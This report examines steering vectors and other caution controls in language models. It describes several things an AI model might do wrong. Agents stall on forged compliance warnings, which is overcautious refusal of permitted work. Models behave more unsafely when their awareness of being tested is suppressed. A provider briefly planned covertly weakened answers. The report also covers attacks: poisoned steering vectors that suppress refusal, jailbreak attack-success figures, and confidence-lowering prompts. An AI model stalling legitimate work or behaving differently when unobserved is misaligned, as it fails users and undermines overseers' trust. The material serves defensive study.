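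Proof of origin doesn't solve this problem. A publisher can supply a certificate showing that the vector comes from the accompanying texts, and the operator can recompute the vector to confirm it, but the certificate is still valid if the texts themselves are corrupt.

Reading the texts doesn't help much either. Aidakhmetov and colleagues had a capable model screen them for anything harmful or suspicious. It flagged all 128 harmful prompts in a control set and none of the harmless ones, but only 17 of 960 corrupted texts. Testing the vector on harmless prompts is no better, because a corrupted vector works as advertised on them. In six of eight combinations of model and purpose, the rates at which corrupted and clean vectors produced the advertised behaviour were within 7 percentage points of each other.

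Measuring the vector's angle to the refusal direction was much more informative. Clean vectors were nearly perpendicular to it, with absolute cosines of at most 0.10. Corrupted vectors had average cosines of 0.22 to 0.59 with the opposite direction, which suppresses refusal. Removing this overlap from the corrupted vectors eliminated about 82% of the added attack success on average, and changed how often they produced their advertised behaviour by at most 9 points.

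An attacker who knows about this check could try to pass it. When Aidakhmetov and colleagues limited the cosine to 0.10 in the combination where the attack had worked best, the attacker kept only 3% of the added attack success. They tried this on one vector in one model, and their study covers only two models, with 2 and 8 billion parameters.

The repair worked far better here than in Li and colleagues' audit of ordinary vectors, probably because these corrupted vectors weaken safety mainly through the refusal direction, while ordinary ones can weaken it in other ways. The operator therefore also has to test a downloaded vector on plain and disguised harmful requests, at the strength the product will use.

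Operators are safest building the vector from prompts they wrote or chose themselves. This precaution matters most for risk appetite and confidence, because Aidakhmetov and colleagues tested only attacks on refusal, and a refusal test would not reveal a vector that secretly made a model more willing to gamble.

### Whether a prompt can do what steering does

Most attackers can only write text. If a prompt could put a model into the same internal state as a steering vector, every successful steering experiment would mean that a prompt could cause the same behavior. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, April 2026) proves that a prompt can almost never reproduce a steered state. "Non-surjective" means that there are activations no prompt can produce.

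A model accepts a limited number of tokens, so the number of possible prompts is finite, and each prompt produces one activation at a given layer and token. Activation space is continuous, so these activations leave almost all of it empty. If prompts could produce only whole numbers, for example, adding 0.37 to one would always give a number that no prompt could produce.

The proof compares the steered activation on one prompt with the ordinary activation on any other:

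*g* = ‖(activation on the other prompt) − (activation on this prompt + *a*·*v*)‖²

The two match only if *g* is zero. For a fixed pair of prompts, *g* is a smooth function of the model's weights, of a kind that is zero either everywhere or only on a vanishingly small set of weights. Mishra and colleagues show that it isn't zero everywhere. Training starts from random weights, so the probability of a match is zero, and ordinary training doesn't change this. The result holds for random vectors and for differences in means. If someone designs a vector to force a match at one token, the activations almost surely differ again at the next.

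The theorem rules out only exact matches between prompted and steered activations, so a prompt could still produce an activation close enough to the steered one to have the same effect. The theorem would apply even to a steering vector too small to change any word of the reply. Mishra and colleagues leave near-matches to future work. Their proof also doesn't cover the rounding that real computers do, although their experiments gave similar results in a heavily rounded model.

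Those experiments are better evidence about near-matches. In three models with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters, the researchers compared the activations on each prompt with those that every token in the vocabulary would produce. This recovered the original prompt when the model wasn't steered, but no token came close to matching the steered activations. The nearest tokens usually spelled out the original prompt, and the model responded to it as it would without steering.

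Filling the prompt with 32 or 64 examples of a model complying with harmful requests also made Llama 3.2 1B refuse less, but it moved the model's activations further from the steered ones. The prompt therefore weakened refusal by changing the activations in a different way than steering did. This limits what steering experiments can reveal about hosted models, but it doesn't mean those models are safe from such prompts.

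Text and steering can also have similar effects without producing identical activations. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* found added text that made Gemma 2 2B reply in German, then used the average change it caused in the activations as a steering vector. The vector produced German for 67% of 30 prompts at normal strength and 80% at double strength. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) derives the exact condition under which a prompt and a steering edit make the same change to an activation. That condition depends on the activation, so a match at one token may not hold at the next, which fits the April result.

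An evaluator should therefore report resistance to prompts and resistance to steering as separate figures, because the two can differ. Mishra and colleagues cite Anthropic results in which Claude 4.5 gave almost no unsafe responses in standard tests. When Anthropic used steering to suppress the model's awareness that it was being tested, unsafe behaviour increased, to 8% in one trial.

### Training against attacks on the activations

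Developers can also use activation edits to make a model more robust. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024), Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues used an automated search to find small changes to the activations that would make a model comply with a harmful request. They then trained the model to refuse despite those changes. Many different prompts may rely on similar internal changes, so training against the changes could protect against prompts nobody has thought of.

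The table gives attack success rates for Llama 3 8B. The last column combines the newer method with related training that alters the embeddings of the prompt's tokens, so the newer method doesn't account for all of the improvement.

| Attack | Original model | Refusal training | Refusal and adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 8.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Automated rewording (PAIR) | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
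| Reply that the attacker begins | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| Text optimised by computer (GCG) | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many examples plus optimised text | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0% |

The model's score on a general knowledge test fell only slightly, from 63.8% to 61.3%, and it still answered 99.8% of harmless requests. But Sheshadri and colleagues found ways to break it by hand.

All these attacks use text, and a model that resists them may not resist steering. Mishra and colleagues used 572 harmful requests to test ordinary models and a version of Llama 3 8B with latent adversarial training. Their text attack influences how the reply begins. They scored replies by looking for stock phrases, which probably inflates the rates, including those measured without an attack.

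| Model | No attack | Simple text attack | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16% | 96% | 98% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 48% | 77% | 100% |
| Llama 3 8B | 4% | 93% | 99% |
| Llama 3 8B with latent adversarial training | 0% | 0% | 91% |

Latent adversarial training stopped the text attack completely but reduced the success of steering by only 8 points. One possible reason is that the adversary in training could make only limited changes to the activations, and only on the prompt's tokens, while Mishra and colleagues also steered the reply's tokens. The training is therefore more useful for a hosted model than for one whose weights are public.

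Activation consistency training, a later method, trains a model to process a disguised request much as it would the plain one. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) tests whether subtracting the direction associated with this defence undoes it. The results varied by model. In Phi-4-reasoning, Gemma 4 E4B and GPT-OSS 20B, the direction had some effect, but the researchers found no strength that cleanly switched the behaviour. This suggests that the defence doesn't depend on a single direction in those models, though a wider search might find a way to reverse it.

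### Attacks on stated confidence

Text can also change how sure a model says it is. Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, tried to lower the confidence that models stated on medical questions, common misconceptions and yes-or-no puzzles. They mainly attacked Llama 3 8B and GPT-3.5, either by making small edits to the wording or by adding a reusable string of words to the instructions.

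The most effective wording attack tested on both models, which used synonyms and swapped or missing words, lowered confidence on 42.5% of questions. The average drop was 17.6 points on those questions and 7.6 points over all questions. The attack also changed 42% of the answers that had been right, which may do more harm than the lower confidence. On the larger GPT-4o, a similar attack lowered average confidence by 4.8 points and changed 13% of the right answers.

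The reusable strings were less consistent. The largest drop in average confidence was 29.5 points, but the same method produced average drops of 10.3 points on Llama 3 8B and only 1.6 on GPT-3.5. Random words related to confidence had almost no effect on average.

Stated confidence otherwise changed little. When Obadinma and Zhu deleted most of the words in a question, average confidence changed by less than 15 points. Attacks designed only to cause wrong answers lowered it by at most 5 points. This stability isn't reassuring, because the models seem to state high confidence almost regardless of the question. They seem to change it a great deal only when someone explicitly tells them to.

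The usual defences against hostile prompts worked poorly. Rephrasing the prompt changed the model's stated confidence even when there was no attack, sometimes more than the attack did. Filters for unnatural text missed most of the successful attacks.

In a medicines tool, a wrong answer that sounds certain is more dangerous than an answer that sounds too unsure, but the study tested only attacks that lower confidence. Obadinma and Zhu say that attacks could also raise confidence, though by less because it is already high. Lowering it could still disrupt a product. If an operator withholds answers below 80% confidence, an attack that reduces a rating from 90% to 70% blocks an answer that may be right.

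No comparable study seems to have attacked risk appetite through text. In Lee and colleagues' slot machine experiment, changes to the prompt alone made bankruptcy far more common, which suggests that such an attack would be possible, although they were trying to explain the betting and did not set out to design an attack.

### False warnings that stop an agent

Some attackers want a model to do less. If an agent stops at any sign of danger, anyone who can fake such a sign can stop it, for instance a competitor who wants to delay a company's orders. In November 2026, Xiao tested this in *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* on three agents that use tools to do office work. A document or record the agent read during its work contained a fake compliance notice from an unverified source, while the official records showed no problem. The right response was to carry on, after checking if necessary.

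Xiao ran 51 tasks with and without the false warning, first with an ordinary prompt and then with one that told the agent to prioritize caution. A task counts as stalled if the agent completed it without the warning but not with it.

| Model | Tasks stalled: ordinary → cautious prompt | Tasks completed without a warning: ordinary → cautious prompt |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21.6% → 64.7% | 98% → 90% |
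| GPT-5.4 | 27.5% → 41.2% | 88% → 71% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.8% → 86.3% | 96% → 96% |

The cautious prompt made every agent easier to stall. Gemini went from the hardest to stall under the ordinary prompt to the easiest under the cautious one. When there was no warning, it still completed as many tasks as it had under the ordinary prompt, so an operator who tested only tasks without warnings would have concluded that the extra caution did no harm.

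The agents also responded partly to alarming language rather than to the facts. In a small test with seven tasks, a document really was under a legal restriction. DeepSeek stopped every time when the restriction was worded as a warning, but never when it was stated as plain fact. The gap was smaller for the other two models and could be chance, and it didn't reappear consistently in a second set of tasks. Still, the result means more caution can leave an agent open to false alarms without making it notice real dangers.

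As a defence, Xiao labelled each piece of information with how far the agent should trust its source, and told the agent to check doubtful warnings against official records before stopping. On 15 document tasks with false warnings, the defence raised completion rates from those under the cautious prompt: from 27% to 100% for DeepSeek, from 13% to 100% for Gemini, and from 33% to 73% for GPT-5.4. Gemini had also completed every task with the ordinary prompt, so its gain only reversed the harm from the extra caution. The defence was less effective on 16 publishing tasks, where GPT-5.4 improved only from 31% to 38%.

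Forging the trust label had little effect on the document tasks, because the agents compared it with the official record. An attacker who could alter that record made the agents stop at least 93% of the time, which was the correct response to the altered record. The defence therefore depends on records that outsiders can't change and on accurate labels. Xiao supplied the labels and didn't test a way to verify them in a real product. The defence also didn't reliably protect confidential data. In the publishing tasks, leaks fell from four of seven to one for Gemini but rose from two to three for GPT-5.4.

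Limiting what outsiders can write may be simpler. Twelve of the 63 tasks Xiao considered couldn't carry the false warning because their tools discarded free text. A retail system that accepts only an item number and a quantity has no field for a fake legal notice, although an attacker might find another way in.

Xiao made the agents cautious with a prompt, and nobody seems to have repeated the test with steering. A fixed vector could well leave an agent more vulnerable to false warnings, because a prompt can include an instruction to check warnings first, while the vector pushes the agent towards caution whether a warning is true or false. Anthropic's vectors for caution and paranoia made a programming agent less destructive, but the company didn't report whether the vectors also made the agent easier to stall. An operator who steers an agent towards caution should test it with false warnings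 as well as real ones.

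## Choosing between steering and other ways to set caution

An operator can make a model more cautious by steering it, writing an instruction in the prompt, withholding answers that are unlikely to be right, fine-tuning the model, or having a separate classifier check requests and replies. Most steering experiments compare a steered model with an unsteered one, so they show that steering has an effect, but not that it is the best way to get that effect.

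### Five methods compared

| Method | Fineness of control | Cost | Access needed | Ease of audit | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written instruction | Coarse in amount, but can state exact conditions | A few extra tokens per request | Text only | Anyone can read it, but its effect needs testing | The model ignores it or overreacts |
| Threshold outside the model | Fine | Low if the model's probabilities are available, higher if it must answer several times | Probabilities or repeated answers | One number to check, plus the quality of the estimates | It withholds right answers or passes wrong ones |
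| Fine-tuning | Fixed for each trained copy | Data, training and testing for each copy | Weights, or a provider's tuning service | The change is hard to read, but each copy stays the same | Unrelated behaviour may change in any reply |
| Separate classifier | Adjustable for each topic | A second model checks every request | Text only | The operator can log every decision | It blocks harmless requests or misses disguised ones |
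| Steering | Fine, but uneven | Little computation per reply, but a long search and many tests for each model | Activations | The edit doesn't appear in the transcript | It may damage the text, weaken refusal or do nothing |

Access often settles the choice, because usually only the provider of a hosted model can steer it.

For withholding doubtful answers, a threshold outside the model has a clear advantage because ordinary software enforces it exactly, whereas models follow a threshold stated in the prompt only loosely. An outside threshold still depends on how accurately someone or something estimates whether each answer is right, but a bad estimate can't garble the answer. The equivalent for risk appetite is a hard limit on what an agent can do, such as a maximum purchase amount. This caps the loss from a bad gamble without changing how the agent weighs risks below the limit.

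Fine-tuning suits a setting that rarely changes, since each level of caution requires training and testing a separate copy of the model. Narrow training data can also have broad side effects, as happened with the models trained on insecure code.

### Prompting against steering

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared prompting, fine-tuning and several kinds of steering on Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The task was to work a concept, such as baseball, into replies to ordinary requests. A judge model scored each reply from 0 to 2 on fluency, on following the request and on including the concept, and the overall score was the harmonic mean:

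score = 3 / (1/fluency + 1/request + 1/concept)

A reply with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets 1.5 overall. A zero on any of the three makes the overall score zero, so a method gets no credit for forcing the concept into gibberish. Prompting scored highest, followed by fine-tuning. Sparse autoencoder features were not competitive.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, partly overturned the result for sparse autoencoders in May. They suspected the features had poor labels, so they matched each feature's activity to the tags people put on Stack Exchange posts, and they chose a separate steering strength for each feature. On several sets of topics, steering Gemma 2 9B with these features scored about as well as fine-tuning had in the original benchmark, but prompting still did better overall.

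The features now introduced the intended concept nearly as well as prompts did, so most of the remaining gap probably comes from worse fluency or worse answers to the request. Jørgensen and Hansen describe feature steering as controlled damage to the model, which makes it less useful in production. They add that comparing steering with prompting can seem unfair to steering, because developers train models to follow instructions. That objection may matter to researchers studying how models work, but for operators this training is a reason to use instructions.

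Neither study tested caution. *RealControlBench* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) came closer with a test of tool use. An agent receives a request and a list of tools. It should call a tool if it can, ask for any missing details it needs, and abstain if no tool fits. When the right decision is to ask or abstain, a scripted reply supplies the missing detail or tool, and the agent has to complete the call. In a separate test, the model judges whether an agent's next command is safe.

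The table shows the best result among five or six steering methods for each model and test.

| Test | Model | No control | Instruction | Best steering method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right first decision | Qwen3 8B | 32.0% | 40.5% | 42.0% |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 25.7% | 41.0% | 29.2% |
| | Gemma 2 9B | 38.7% | 65.7% | 46.3% |
| Right decision and successful follow-up | Qwen3 8B | 13.0% | 24.5% | 18.3% |
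| | Llama 3.1 8B | 2.0% | 20.8% | 4.0% |
| | Gemma 2 9B | 20.5% | 45.3% | 26.5% |
| Right judgement of safety | Qwen3 8B | 37.2% | 46.9% | 48.3% |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 34.7% | 51.1% | 46.1% |
| | Gemma 2 9B | 33.8% | 48.9% | 51.1% |

Picking the best method after seeing the results favours steering, but the instruction still won six of the nine comparisons. Two of steering's three wins were on safety judgements, but neither method made these models useful judges, since guessing between "safe" and "unsafe" would score about 50%.

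The follow-up results matter most for a product. On Qwen, the steering method that did best on first decisions narrowly beat the instruction there, but it completed the follow-up in only 16.3% of cases, compared with 24.5% for the instruction. This may be because a fixed vector keeps pushing the agent to ask or abstain after the missing detail has arrived, while an instruction can limit asking to cases where something is missing.

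Steering did outperform the instruction on longer conversations, but few attempts succeeded with either method. Out of 600 conversations, the best steering method completed 63 on Qwen, 42 on Llama and 7 on Gemma, compared with 57, 28 and 6 for the instruction.

Instructions are also much better than steering at specifying exact content. Cai and colleagues tried to make models follow five simple rules, such as avoiding commas. Average compliance was 90% to 96% with instructions and 28% to 39% with the best steering methods. No steering method ever made a model end its reply with the sentence "Hope this helps!" An operator who needs a medicines tool to end with a poisons helpline number would therefore do better to put that in the instructions.

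These benchmarks don't test gradual control, where steering did better than prompting in the experiments on risk appetite. The benchmark models are also small. Larger ones probably follow instructions better, which would favour prompting further. In agents, even a one-line reminder came close to the best steering setting. An operator should therefore start with an instruction, and try steering if the product needs a degree of caution that no wording produces reliably.

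### The cost of a separate classifier

Claude Fable 5, a commercial model that Anthropic released to the public in June 2026, relies heavily on separate classifiers, according to its system card. It has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which only vetted partners can use, but classifiers screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, the development of leading AI models, and attempts to train a rival model on Claude's replies. When a classifier triggers in Anthropic's apps, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user gets a notice. Developers who connect their own software get a refusal that includes the category of the reason, and they can choose to have the older model answer.

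The card's results on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of coding tasks, give a measure of how much this lowers performance. Mythos 5 scored 88.0% and Opus 4.8 scored 82.7%. Fable 5 switched to Opus 4.8 in 20.9% of its attempts and scored 84.3%, so its gain over Opus 4.8 was less than a third of Mythos 5's.

Anthropic had put broad coverage ahead of precision to launch sooner. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by August the company had cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, although work in areas such as virology and toxicology remained off limits.

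An operator can adjust a classifier without retraining the main model. A false alarm also does less harm than a bad steering edit, because the user still gets a coherent answer from a model that the company has already tested. But the classifier doesn't make the main model more careful with the requests it lets through, so it can't replace a control on tone or risk appetite.

### Hidden safeguards in Claude Fable 5

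The card that Anthropic published on June 9 described a different safeguard against helping rivals develop leading models. According to the passage that the programmer Willison (2026) quoted on his blog, this safeguard would "not be visible to the user". Fable 5 would keep answering, but Anthropic would make it less effective, for example by changing the prompt, adding steering vectors or fine-tuning it slightly. The company expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

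Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported fierce objections to the covert limits from open-model researchers, a former White House adviser and former Anthropic employees. Under those limits, a user could receive a deliberately weakened answer and have no way to know it.

Anthropic reversed the policy within two days and apologised. On June 11 it replaced the passage in the card. According to the changelog, these requests now fall back visibly to an Opus model. The revised description of the safeguard no longer mentions steering vectors.

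The episode doesn't establish that Anthropic steered any customer's request, because the original wording listed steering as one of several possible methods. Some hidden safeguard did run, because the revised card says the launched version modified Claude's capabilities as it ran. The card also reports that early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures and signs of apparent distress in the model. The launched version did not increase those signs compared with the model without the safeguard. Anthropic doesn't say which method caused the failures.

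In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced, Anthropic said it had hidden the safeguard because users can probe a visible one, and making it robust enough to withstand that takes time. It said a hidden safeguard can also be narrower and produce fewer false alarms. Anthropic concluded that hiding it had been "the wrong tradeoff", and warned that the visible version would block more harmless requests for a while.

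In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the blogger thezvi accepts that a visible safeguard shows attackers exactly what triggers it, but argues that hiding it does more harm. If a hidden safeguard affects 0.03% of requests but makes people suspicious about 3% of them, they suspect a hundred times as many requests as it affects, and every odd answer about machine learning starts to look like sabotage. He would rather have a visible safeguard that triggers ten times as often. The 3% is his illustration, not a measurement, but the argument doesn't depend on the exact figure, because users can't check how often a hidden safeguard triggers.

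Reading the 319-page document that contained the policy also wouldn't have shown a user which answers the policy had changed. Without knowing this, outside researchers who tested Fable 5 on tasks that triggered the safeguard could have mistaken a deliberate limit for a lack of ability.

Most caution settings have even less reason to be secret. Hiding a safeguard makes sense only if someone wants to get past it, and a customer gains nothing by evading a warning that an answer about a medicine may be wrong. The operator of such a tool can disclose the caution setting and mark the replies it changed. When the tool withholds an answer, it should also say whether the model lacked the information, the operator's threshold blocked the answer, or the request seemed harmful. Otherwise a customer may take "I can't answer that" to mean that the medicine is dangerous. For harmful requests, the operator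 can disclose each refusal without revealing the exact cut-off.

### Reading activations and changing them

Anthropic's better-documented use of activations is reading them without changing them. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that this has become more urgent because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who monitor only the text may miss misbehaviour. Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into words, though its researchers don't yet consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

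*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one such tool. One copy of a model turns an activation into a written description, and another tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. The two are trained together to make the rebuilt activation accurate, which pushes the descriptions to include more of the activation's information. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the tool revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but its output didn't mention this.

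Reading activations is safer than changing them because a mistaken edit directly affects the reply. A monitor that only reads activations may raise a false alarm or miss a problem, but it leaves the reply unchanged, and the operator decides what to do about an alarm. Simple directions also seem to work best for reading. In AxBench, methods such as difference in means were the best at detecting a concept, although prompting was better at producing it.

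Anthropic also steers models as part of its testing. For Mythos 5, the Fable 5 card lists experiments that suppressed the model's awareness of being evaluated and of being graded. A side effect of this steering may spoil an experiment, but it doesn't reach customers. None of this is a caution setting that customers can adjust. Companies don't usually publish such details of how they control their models, so other products could use steering without outsiders knowing.

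### A release procedure for an invented product

Suppose a pharmacy chain is building an assistant on an open-weight model to answer customers' questions about medicines. The figures below are invented. A classifier sends questions about overdoses to a pharmacist. For every other question, the model writes an answer without steering, and a separate predictor estimates the probability that the answer is right. The assistant withholds the answer if the estimate is below 80% and sends it unchanged if the estimate is above 90%. If the estimate is between 80% and 90%, the model writes the answer again with a steering vector that makes the wording more tentative.

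The operator first limits the strength to either 0.5 or 1, because replies in early trials start to contain invented facts at 1.5. The server rejects any strength that isn't on its approved list, so neither an employee nor the wording of a question can raise it.

Before testing the settings on 1,000 new questions in the 80% to 90% band, the operator decides to reject any setting that turns a right answer wrong or adds an unfounded warning in more than ten replies. Pharmacists then read the replies at each setting. The unsteered model gets 150 of the questions wrong.

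| Setting | Wrong answers that sound certain, out of 150 | Right answers that became wrong, out of 850 | Replies with an invented warning, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 120 | – | 4 |
| Instruction to express doubt | 95 | 2 | 5 |
| Steering at 0.5 | 60 | 3 | 6 |
| Steering at 1 | 35 | 31 | 48 |

At a strength of 0.5, steering does new damage to at most five replies and halves the number of wrong answers that sound certain. At 1, it prevents another 25 such answers but turns 31 right answers wrong and adds 44 invented warnings, so the operator rejects that setting. If the instruction had worked as well as the weaker steering, the operator would have chosen it because it is easier to maintain. The operator also tests each setting on several hundred harmful requests, both plain and disguised, which is enough to detect a modest rise in attack success. Another test set contains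 harmless questions that sound alarming, such as how much paracetamol is too much for a child.

For each reply, the assistant logs the model version, the steering vector, the layer, the strength and the estimated probability. Anyone investigating a complaint needs this record because the conversation alone doesn't show whether steering was on. Health questions are private, so the operator restricts who can read their text and deletes it sooner than the logged settings. The customer sees a note that the assistant is unsure of the answer.

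The assistant also needs a fallback for when steering fails. If the rewritten reply repeats itself, breaks off or contradicts the original answer, the assistant sends the unsteered original. That answer lacks the doubt that steering was supposed to add, so the assistant adds a fixed sentence to ask the customer to check with a pharmacist. If more than 2% of rewritten replies fail in a day, the server switches steering off for everyone until someone finds the cause. A brainstorming tool that steers towards boldness wouldn't need the extra sentence, because its unsteered model is already more cautious than the steered one.

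When the operator updates the model, they have to rebuild the vector, search for the best layer again and repeat every test, because the vector and the test results came from the old weights. The operator also has to retest after changing the assistant's instructions or the predictor, since either change can affect which answers get steered or how the model responds. The old version stays in service until the new one passes. The operator tests the plain instruction in each round too, and can stop steering if a newer model expresses enough doubt with the instruction alone.
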